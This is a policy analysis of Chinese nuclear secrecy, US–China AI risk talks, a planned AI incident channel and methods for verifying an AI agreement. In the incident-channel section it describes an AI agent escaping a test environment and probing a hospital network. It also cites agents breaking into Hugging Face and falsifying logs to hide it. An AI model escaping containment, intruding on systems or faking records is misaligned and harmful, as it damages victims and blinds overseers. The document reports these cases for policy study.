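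The text does not specify a date, the participants or the first topic, and it does not mention limits on weapons, exchanges of data or inspections. Proliferation usually means the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, so that part of the agreed subject need not concern the three powers' own arsenals. China could use it to complain about Japan, which Li had accused in October of accumulating plutonium with no credible civilian use.

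The declaration omits one assurance from the five nuclear powers' statement of January 2022, that they were not aiming nuclear weapons at one another. But it commits China to a separate nuclear dialogue with the United States and Russia, which China had not accepted before. Lebanon24, summarising an analysis in the American magazine Responsible Statecraft, treats this as the main advance. It also reports that Xi suggested channels for communication and crisis management, which the declaration leaves out.

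Xi restated China's support for complete nuclear disarmament but left out its usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out the omission. As a host trying to secure a joint statement, Xi had good reason to leave the demand out, and Mao had repeated the refusal only five weeks earlier.

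Trump's account of what China wanted may be more important. He told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they asked whether he would reduce his own by 2,000. That would leave roughly 1,700 of the approximately 3,700 warheads in the American stockpile, still almost three times the outside estimate for China. This condition would be much easier to meet than Fu Cong's demand in 2020 that the United States come down to China's level, and it is close to the 50 per cent cut that China asked for in 1982. But the figure comes only from Trump, who may have been illustrating the difficulty instead of reporting an offer.

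Little happened in the following days. Trump told Reuters that limiting nuclear weapons was "a very hard thing for me as a president to do", but promised to keep raising the issue. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

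On 20 November Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, whether with Washington alone or with Washington and Beijing together. He told Interfax that, as he understood it, China's position had not changed. He also said that nuclear risks could not be separated from other influences on strategic stability, including new military technologies, which could make the agenda much longer. A few days later, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said diplomats would continue the work but had not yet planned three-way consultations on nuclear risks, Life.ru reported.

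China, Russia and the United States could start with measures that two of them already share. ECFR suggests a three-way agreement on launch notifications, since Russia already has separate agreements with the other two. China could also set up a round-the-clock centre for exchanging urgent messages, like those in Washington and Moscow. On 11 September 2001, the American centre used its link to reassure Russia that the heightened US alert was not directed at it. Neither measure would require China to say how many weapons it has.

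### Explanations for the refusal

Chinese officials usually explain their refusal by the gap between the arsenals. Analysts have suggested other motives, each of which would likely produce somewhat different behaviour.

| Possible main reason | What China would be expected to do |
|---|---|
| Using talks as leverage | Start and stop talks according to other disputes, and name a price for resuming them |
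| Distrust of Washington | Give other countries the information it withholds from the United States |
| Military control of information | Let diplomats discuss policy but give them no data to offer |
| Playing for time | Refuse limits while it builds, and become readier to accept them later |
| Survivability | Hide locations, and become more open as its weapons become harder to destroy |

The events of 2024 fit the leverage explanation well. China stopped the talks because of US arms sales to Taiwan and left it to Washington to make amends. But it has not publicly offered to declare its warheads if the sales end, and it had already kept their number secret for decades. Leverage therefore helps explain when China attends talks but doesn't account for what it refuses to disclose.

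Distrust has clearly grown. Besides the arms sales, in its white paper China blames an unnamed country, plainly the United States, for seeking "absolute strategic superiority", and Washington has accused China of secret nuclear tests. Distrust probably helps explain why China has a binding launch notification agreement with Russia but not with the United States. Yet there is no public sign that China has given even Russia a count of Chinese warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated inspections despite distrusting each other, and inspections are much less necessary between governments that trust each other.

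The evidence that military control explains the secrecy is weaker. The white paper says that command of the nuclear forces is highly centralised under the Central Military Commission, but this concerns who can order a launch, not who decides what to publish. Earlier episodes give the explanation some support, such as General Qian's power to block contact between weapons laboratories. Nothing public from 2023 to 2026 shows officers overruling diplomats who wanted to release data. The same armed forces give Russia the coordinates of army units near the border because China's leaders agreed to it. Xi chairs the commission, so he could presumably order a similar disclosure about nuclear weapons, even if military habits make secrecy the default.

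China is plausibly playing for time, since its officials keep saying "at this stage" while the arsenal grows. A freeze in 2023 would have held China to perhaps 500 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China would then negotiate from a stronger position, but its argument about unequal forces would be weaker. It was also refusing to disclose numbers long before the build-up.

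New START's ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers would hardly interfere with China's build-up. ECFR cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China is unlikely to exceed that ceiling even if it loads every launcher. The FAS estimates support his view, since they add up to 567 such missile launchers and bombers. China could therefore promise to stay under 700 and still finish filling its silos, so wanting more time to build up would be a poor explanation for refusing such an offer. ECFR warns, however, that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification, so the United States and Russia would soon want to know how many launchers China had loaded.

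### Whether a larger force needs less secrecy

Survivability is the most convincing reason for hiding mobile launchers. By that reasoning, China will be able to disclose more as its force grows, since an attacker who must find and destroy hundreds of missiles gains little from learning the total. According to Rust's summary, Wu Riqiang made a related argument in *International Security* in 2025. China used to regard most risk reduction measures as a danger to its ability to retaliate, but Wu argued that with a more secure arsenal it might be entering a "new era" in which it could safely take part in them.

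The record since then partly supports Wu. China gave notice of another Pacific missile test in July 2026 and agreed to the Shenzhen dialogue. Both steps concern risk reduction, as he predicted, although China had already given notice of a test in 2024 and the dialogue has no date. China has disclosed nothing more about the size of its arsenal, even though it has at least doubled since 2019 by most outside estimates.

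One reply is that missile defence has raised the number of weapons China needs. In May 2025 China and Russia jointly condemned Golden Dome, the American plan for a global missile defence with interceptors in space. By December the Pentagon had awarded eighteen contracts for prototype space-based interceptors, according to the Arms Control Association.

Suppose China has 400 missiles that can reach the United States, and a surprise attack destroys 90 per cent of them, leaving 40. If the United States fires two interceptors at each remaining missile, and each interceptor has an independent 50 per cent chance of hitting, about ten missiles get through. With four interceptors per missile, two or three get through. Chinese planners, who would have to rely on the missiles that survive, may therefore consider a force of 400 small.

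This is a good reason to build more missiles, and Rust notes that adding missiles and decoys costs much less than adding interceptors. It is a weaker reason to hide the size of the stockpile. American planners would want to know how many missiles would survive an attack and how many warheads and decoys each one carried, and they could not work out either from a declaration that China had 700 warheads.

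The other reply concerns accurate conventional weapons. According to ECNS, the joint statement also objected to American work on "left-of-launch" attacks, which would destroy missiles and their supporting facilities before the missiles could be fired. The white paper also criticizes American intermediate-range missiles in Asia. Beijing might fear that an American president would be more willing to use such weapons than nuclear ones, especially if Washington thought China's no-first-use pledge would keep it from responding with nuclear weapons.

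A larger arsenal gives less protection against this kind of attack if much of it depends on a few places. China is believed to keep most of its warheads in storage, so an enemy that collapsed the tunnel entrances at the main storage sites could cut hundreds of warheads off from their missiles. China also has few command posts and early-warning radars. It would have reason to hide the details of these places however many silos it built, and a full data exchange with inspections would reveal some of those details.

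If China becomes able to launch on warning, it will depend less on its silo missiles surviving an attack. Foreign analysts already know where those silos are, so declaring them would reveal little. The warning sensors and communications would become more sensitive, because an attacker who disabled them could stop the launch order from arriving in time.

These replies justify secrecy about warhead stores, command links, mobile launchers and what each missile carries, but they are much weaker reasons for withholding a national total.

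## 2024–2026: US–China talks on AI risk

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, two months before China suspended the nuclear consultations. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI again at their three meetings in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen.

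So far the two governments have agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other of accidents, but not to limit AI. Two items in the table are based on statements by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who proposed the warning system.

| Date | Commitment | Kind of openness | What the other side would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement | The other government's stated policy |
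| May 2026 | Open a government dialogue on AI | Decision to talk | Nothing yet |
| September 2026 | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI | Talks | How the other government sees the risks |
| September 2026 | Set up a channel for AI incidents | Notice | That something has gone wrong, if the other side reports it |
| November 2026, as Bessent expected | Exchange practices for testing advanced models | Exchange of methods | How the other side tests, but not necessarily its results |
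| November 2026, according to Bessent | Keep humans involved in major military operations | Statement | The other government's stated policy |

None of the six is an inspection or a data exchange like the one under New START. In the published accounts, none provides for verification.

### Human control over weapons

The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not mention AI that might help a leader reach that decision, for instance by interpreting radar data or ranking targets. Britain, France and the United States had promised more broadly in 2022 to keep humans involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out such a decision.

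If China used AI to identify incoming missiles, a leader might have five minutes to decide whether to believe a warning, and no time to do more than accept the computer's conclusion. China would still be keeping its commitment to human control, because a human would make the decision. This could become a practical problem if China is preparing to launch its silo missiles on warning, as American intelligence agencies believe.

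Inspectors would have to study the software and procedures of a nuclear command system to check the promise, which neither country is likely to allow. The statement therefore has the same weakness as the 1998 detargeting announcement. It may still be of some use inside each government, because an official who opposes automating part of the launch process can now cite the president's commitment.

Bessent described a wider understanding after the Shenzhen summit. On 20 November 2026 he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which is much broader. If a commander orders an attack and armed drones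 then choose their own targets, a human has launched the operation but may have had no part in the later decisions.

The Chinese account is vaguer and does not mention military operations. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The more specific wording is Bessent's, though China may well have agreed to what he described.

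### The September agreement

Trump and Xi decided at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to a Tsinghua University research centre's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The opening meeting, which officials then planned for September, would be the first US–Chinese dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

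Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials during trade negotiations in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the agenda left out American controls on chip exports and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

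The presidents approved the result during Xi's state visit to Washington that week. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text. Its seventh item, three sentences long, sets up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", schedules the next exchange for November and establishes "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". It does not require either country to provide any information. According to a separate paragraph, the two militaries want to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

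The American text has nearly the same content but calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use this term (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to the Indian newspaper Mint, and kept writing "artificial intelligence".

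In most technical writing, superintelligence means a system that far surpasses human abilities. A channel limited to such systems would not cover an ordinary AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers. Neither government seems to intend such a narrow reading, but they have published different names for what they are supposed to warn each other about.

### How the incident channel might work

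Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks by itself. The agent gets out of its test environment and begins probing an American hospital's network. For a warning to reach Washington, the company has to notice this and tell the Chinese government. Officials in Beijing then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report, and send a message to someone there who can act on it. If the warning arrives in time, the hospital can disconnect its systems, and the American government has a reason not to treat the intrusion as a Chinese attack.

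The two governments have published no rules for any of these steps. A week before the Shenzhen summit ended, Bessent said only that they had agreed to a direct channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Specialists interviewed by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, suggested how the two countries might notify each other of AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, thought each country would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments could then agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to handle the messages. He expected unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to be one of the triggers. Kyle Chan of the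 Brookings Institution thought the two sides would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks using AI, and said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

Missile launch notifications are easier to arrange than notifications of AI incidents. China's armed forces choose the time and place of a missile test, so the government can announce it a day ahead. But the government may not learn that a private company has lost control of an AI agent until hours or days afterwards, and the company may not know everything that happened either. VOA cites an incident in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. In such a case, a government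 could unknowingly pass on false information.

An American official who receives no warning also learns very little, because there may have been no incident, the company may have concealed one, or Beijing may have judged it too minor or too embarrassing to report. A government could describe a deliberate cyberattack as an accident, so the recipient would have to check the message against its own technical evidence, as a radar crew checks a missile against the launch notice.

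Triolo thought the channel could stay useful when relations were tense, depending on how well it protected sensitive information. China's suspension of the nuclear consultations gives some reason to doubt this. The AI talks also began within a trade negotiation, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt them. An alert channel might survive such a dispute better than regular meetings, because each government would want to receive warnings even while it refused to talk.

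### The November round

Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

American and Chinese specialists could usefully share methods for testing AI models without a data exchange. For example, American specialists might explain how they put a model in an imitation company network and watch whether it tries to escape. Chinese specialists could then run the same test on their own models without having to report which ones failed. But the methods can also be sensitive. A developer that knows the details of a test can train its model to pass, and a test of whether a model can help make a weapon may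 contain dangerous information.

It is unclear whether officials held a separate round of the AI dialogue in November. The presidents discussed AI on 19 November. The Chinese account of their meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but the summit brought no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The main result Bessent reported was the understanding about military operations, which he attributed to the two presidents. A related body, the Board of Trade, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, but the subject was trade, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

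Some American specialists had not expected much more. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most that US–China relations allowed. He thought cooperation was harder because the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

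American policy also had conflicting aims. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. At the summit Trump opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day he said the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "whoever wins SI wins". Chinese reluctance alone therefore cannot explain why verification was absent from the talks.

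Cui Fan, a trade specialist at a Beijing university, concluded that Washington wants to manage the risks of AI jointly while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). His criticism resembles China's objection to freezing nuclear arsenals at unequal levels. The chip controls add a more practical obstacle, since a Chinese company that disclosed where it trains its models might also reveal how it obtained restricted chips.

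### What Chinese official texts ask for

Xi complained indirectly about the controls during his September visit. He said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and work together to prevent misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*.

China's longer statements on AI set out many principles but few procedures. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, calls for testing AI systems according to their level of risk and for technology that people can review, monitor and trace. A verification agreement could use some of the same terms, but the initiative proposes no way for one government to check another's systems.

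In a December 2021 position paper, China asked states, especially the major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapon systems under human control. Its November 2025 arms control white paper similarly calls for responsible conduct and human control in military AI, but proposes no declarations or inspections to verify them.

China wants binding verification for biological weapons, so it has no objection in principle to checking high-technology laboratories. It also holds that verification measures should belong to a specific treaty, and no treaty limits AI. By that reasoning, Chinese diplomats would have no reason to discuss AI inspections until negotiators had agreed on what to limit. The absence of verification from the official texts is therefore only weak evidence that China would refuse it, but nothing in them suggests that China would accept it.

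Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of influencing opinion to carry out security assessments and register their algorithms. Beijing could share some of the information it collects this way with Washington, but the registers would be an incomplete basis for a data exchange. The rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, and these may include its most capable ones.

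### Proposals from Chinese experts

In September 2026 Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), proposed that the United States and China develop shared terms for AI risks without sharing model parameters or core technology. Parameters are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who obtained them could run a copy of the model.

The incident channel could start using such a vocabulary immediately. If both governments defined "loss of control" in the same way, an official in Beijing would know better when to call Washington. The proposal also resembles the five nuclear powers' glossary, which did not require any of them to disclose weapons.

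Liu's two exclusions would still allow a lot to be disclosed. A country could declare how many advanced chips a data centre contains, or how a model performed in a safety test, without handing over parameters. It is unclear whether Beijing would count such figures as core technology, and the proposal's usefulness to a verifier would probably depend on how that term was defined.

CICIR is affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, and its researchers are closer to the government than most academics are. They can publicly raise an idea that officials are considering, but their articles do not bind the government. Liu's proposal is best read as evidence of what a well-connected Chinese expert considers acceptable to discuss.

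Some Chinese scientists have gone further. In September 2024 Andrew Yao, a prize-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu, met Western colleagues in Venice at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their joint statement called for international funds to support independent research on safety and verification. Researchers would look for ways to check a developer's test results without exposing its secrets. Governments might later use the same methods to check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs.

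Such declarations would amount to a data exchange on AI, which no official Chinese text proposes. Yao and Zhang signed as individuals and had no authority to commit China. But Yao is respected in Beijing, and Xi had written to him that June to praise his work. Scientists of that standing would be unlikely to put their names to verification research if the government regarded the subject as forbidden, but tolerating such research does not mean the government would agree to inspections.

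## What the record implies for verifying a US–China AI agreement

The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI, but researchers have worked out in some detail what inspectors could check under such an agreement. Many of their proposals borrow from nuclear arms control. China has refused inspections of its nuclear weapons for decades but has accepted hundreds of inspections in other areas, so both optimists and pessimists about verifying an AI agreement can cite its record.

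### What inspectors would have to check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets out three things inspectors might have to find out: where a country's AI chips are, whether those chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether a safety test result comes from the model in use. An agreement could cover only the third task, for instance by requiring companies to test before release whether a model can help make biological weapons. But a good result would mean little if the company were training another, untested model at a secret data centre.

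The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of AI far smarter than humans, has published a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, the usual measure of a run's size, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The ban is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. Any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent computing power, would have to be in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

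If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, while 10,000 would take about three days.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a milder agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them, but could still train whatever they liked. This resembles missile launch notification with verification added. The agreement would set no permanent limit on either country, so China could not object, as it did to a nuclear freeze, that it would be locked into inferiority.

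In either case, inspectors would have to check what a country declares and look for what it leaves out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the second task into finding unexplained activity at known data centres and finding hidden data centres. They also warn that a country could obey a technical rule without making its AI safe. For example, a model trained with fewer calculations than the limit might still be dangerous.

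### Methods that exist and methods still in research

Physical inspection is the most developed method. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to show whether anyone removes chips later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits "currently deployable", but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

A chip register would make the visits more useful. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes giving each advanced chip a unique number, recording its owner and carrying out random audits. Suppose the register lists 50,000 chips at one data centre and 1,000 of them are missing. Inspectors who check for 150 randomly chosen chips from the list would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing.

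Inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Researchers propose "compute accounting", in which a data centre logs its work and inspectors add up the time. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 300,000 chip-days available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how 280,000 of them were used, the remaining 20,000 are enough for about 7 × 10²³ calculations, which is below the threshold for MIRI's ban. A second month with the same gap would bring the total to about 1.4 × 10²⁴, above the threshold, so inspectors would have to carry unexplained time forward from month to month.

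Confirming the log is the difficult part. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work and check whether they get the same result, but they would need a computer that both governments trusted not to leak the model. They could also attach devices that record the data passing between chips or the power the chips use.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and chip counts | Whether declared chips are present | Possible now, if the host agrees |
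| Video inspections | Whether a data centre and its chips are where the owner says | Fairly well established |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | New |
| Rerunning declared work | Whether a log is accurate | In research |
| Network and power sensors | Whether chips did work missing from the log | In research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any kind of violation | Possible now, with uncertain results |
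| Satellite images | Large undeclared data centres | Possible now, unreliable for small ones |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates the video inspections and signal-delay checks. In a delay check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds must be within about 750 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could reply from another place.

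Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most of the methods they examined needed years of research, though engineers might design and test one device that attaches to existing chips in less than two years. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that a determined state could probably get round the technical methods, but thought whistleblower programmes and interviews could give some assurance with relatively little preparation. Scher and Thiergart conclude that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. This is awkward for China, which has usually resisted such access in nuclear matters.

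### Ten declared data centres

Suppose each country declares ten data centres and inspectors visit three of them, chosen at random, in each round. If one of the ten is carrying out a forbidden training run and a visit always reveals it, inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of catching it in one round. Over four independent rounds, the chance of missing it every time is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent, so the chance of catching it is about 76 per cent.

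| Case | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A visit always reveals the violation | 30% | 76% |
| A visit reveals it half the time | 15% | 48% |
| The violation lasts for only one round | 30% | 30% |
| The violating site is undeclared | 0% | 0% |

Inspectors could cover all ten sites by the fourth round if they avoided repeat visits, but the host would then know that it could safely misuse a site for a while after each visit. With one round every three months, a company could also finish a short training run between visits. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a forbidden run after the company has trained and copied the model, the other country learns what happened but gets no warning. Unlike a missile, which is still in one place when inspectors find it too late, a finished model could already be on thousands of computers.

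Inspecting declared sites would not reveal undeclared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and concluded that hidden sites are the first part of the problem to become unmanageable. Satellites can reliably pick out data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because such sites need large cooling equipment. In one test, a program for recognising data centres found every one above that size and missed all four below it. But if a government deliberately hid a site, other countries could not rule out one even as large as 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

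Whether satellite monitoring is good enough depends on how many calculations an agreement allows in a training run. Under MIRI's proposed ban, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run in about three days, so satellites would be little help. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined set the limit at 10²⁷ calculations. The same site would need about eight years to reach that limit, and even a site with 100,000 chips would need more than nine months. But a country could spread the work across several smaller sites, and better methods may let developers build dangerous models with fewer calculations.

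For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Only a few companies make the essential parts and machinery for advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. A register of only new chips would miss all of these.

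### Chinese objections to each disclosure

Nobody has asked China for most of these disclosures, so it has never formally objected to them. But its positions on nuclear weapons, the test ban and AI suggest which objections it might raise.

| Disclosure | Likely Chinese objection | Managed access | International inspectorate | Staged duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National total of AI chips | Forces are unequal, and the stronger side should go first | Little help | Could keep the figure confidential | Would help if the United States declared first |
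| Locations of data centres | Locations help an attacker | Could hide the layout but not the place | Little help | Could start with large sites that satellites already show |
| Chip register | It would expose how companies obtained restricted chips | Could mask suppliers' names | Could keep the records from Washington | Could start with new chips |
| Visits to declared sites | Inspectors may spy | Would help most here | Could exclude American inspectors | Could start with trial visits to civil sites |
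| Training logs and test results | They may reveal core technology | Would help if the tools worked | Would help if its computers were secure | Could start with tests of published models |
| Visits to suspected sites | Countries with better satellites could abuse them | Could protect unrelated work | Would need voting rules China accepted | Could require a request for explanation first |

The objection to revealing locations is weaker for data centres than for missiles. China's deterrent relies on some missiles surviving an attack but doesn't rely on data centres surviving one, and foreigners can find the largest data centres without China's help. Rust argues that China's secrecy about its arsenal goes with a defensive nuclear posture, and that giving up the secrecy might mean China was abandoning that posture. China has no comparable AI doctrine that depends on hiding data centres, although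 it would have reason to conceal military ones.

Managed access is promising for safety tests. The developer and inspectors could agree on the test program and run it in a protected part of a chip that releases only the result, so neither would see the other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart doubt, however, that existing chips are secure enough against a government determined to break in.

Chinese scientists have worked on a similar problem for nuclear weapons. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) describes a program that they trained on simulated neutron patterns to tell real warheads from fakes. A plastic wall with 400 holes scrambles the signal so that the program cannot reconstruct the warhead's shape. The work shows Chinese interest in proving a fact to inspectors without revealing secret information, though it does not mean that China would let foreigners use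 such a device on its warheads. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University, similarly argues for independent checks on AI that do not expose trade secrets or model weights (parameters).

Even a well-protected inspection can leak information over time. Daley gives the example of routine reports that show how often a laboratory runs experiments. An analyst who combined them with satellite images and power data might work out the laboratory's schedule. If China gave inspectors less data to prevent this, the United States would doubt its compliance more and would probably ask for more access. Daley thinks better analysis could make this worse, because the tools that catch violations also expose more secrets.

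An international inspectorate would partly answer Sha Zukang's complaint in 1996 that a few technologically advanced countries would decide whom to accuse, though its rules would matter more than its being called international. Belfield proposes an international AI agency backed by an agreement that lets countries import advanced chips only if the agency has certified their regulations. He also proposes that the United States and its allies build the most advanced models together. Beijing could see these proposals as similar to the unequal bargain it long condemned in the NPT.

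MIRI's draft would give China more control, because China and the United States would be the first members of the council that ran the agreement. But it would also support each country's own intelligence work, which Sha wanted to restrict. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) finds that Washington and Beijing disagree about the role the United Nations should play in overseeing AI. A UN inspectorate might therefore satisfy China but lose US support.

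Phasing in the obligations would let each government test the other's behaviour before disclosing more, but the agreement would need dates or numbers for each stage to settle who goes first. If it delayed Chinese declarations until American computing power had fallen "substantially", China alone would decide when that condition was met, as with its demand for "drastic" nuclear cuts.

### The case that China would hide its computing power

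One reading of the record is that China conceals its capabilities in areas where it is behind. It concealed a small nuclear arsenal for decades and might likewise conceal a shortage of chips. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in advanced models and hardware, so it gains by slowing others down while it catches up. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that China could sign an agreement and secretly break it, as the Soviet Union did when it built a huge biological weapons programme after joining the convention banning such weapons.

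The early AI talks provide some support. *MAD problem*, a press article that cites people familiar with the 2024 Geneva meeting, reports that the Chinese delegation refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its controls on advanced chips. It also quotes the nuclear policy expert Tong Zhao, who says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. China's demand in Geneva resembles its suspension of the nuclear consultations over arms sales to Taiwan.

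The plutonium declarations are a more worrying precedent. China stopped publishing its civil plutonium figures without explanation as it expanded reprocessing. It might likewise publish data-centre figures while they are harmless and stop when they become strategically valuable.

But a country that is behind may have more to gain from inspection than the leader. Daley thinks it might welcome advance warning of the leader's training runs, while a leader that expected a lasting advantage would have little reason to give up surprise. This also weakens NIPP's argument, because an agreement that slowed the United States would appeal to China and would require inspectors in both countries. China might still hope to cheat, but it could not benefit from American disclosure for long without appearing to reciprocate.

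### The case that China would accept inspectors

The other reading starts from the inspections China has accepted. China admits foreign inspectors to civil reactors, chemical plants, and army bases near its northern border, and it signed a test ban treaty that would allow inspectors to search for evidence of a nuclear explosion. Most of these arrangements placed similar duties on China's partners, and none gave foreigners access to its nuclear weapons. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, suggests that the IAEA's work with Chinese nuclear regulators could be a useful precedent for AI.

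Data centres resemble chemical plants in that most are commercial, their products have many peaceful uses, and inspectors would have to look for one forbidden activity among many permitted ones. But the chemical weapons ban left no legal stockpile to protect, while an AI agreement would let both countries keep valuable models and secrets.

The type of limit would probably affect China's answer. Freezing each country's number of chips would preserve the American lead. A cap on the size of any single training run would apply equally to both countries, as the ban on nuclear tests does. It would only partly reduce the inequality, though, because the United States has more chips and could still run more copies of existing models.

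Chinese officials have not asked for foreign inspection of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes Xi's 2026 call for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". MIRI sees this as encouraging, but a country can set up such systems on its own. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2026) proposes that the US and Chinese governments promise not to attack the AI systems in each other's nuclear command networks, and that they share safety practices they can openly discuss. Jiang, who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, acknowledges that his measures "fall far short of ideal credible and verifiable assurances".

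The record supports the second reading better for civil data centres, especially if the duties are equal and binding, but the first is more convincing for military ones. An AI agreement that covered only civil sites might not work. Russia could learn something useful about Chinese troops from the border agreements even though they left out nuclear missiles. But if China could train a forbidden model at an exempt military data centre, inspections of its companies would show only that the training was not taking place at those companies.

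### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Nuclear inspectors check physical objects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that experts can measure these objects against objective standards, but have no comparable way to detect what harm an AI system might do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises an earlier, more hopeful study by Baker, who thought verification might be about as manageable as in nuclear arms control if governments concentrated on chips. Chips can be counted, but a given number of them can produce a better model each year, so a limit on chips would need revising more often than a limit on warheads.

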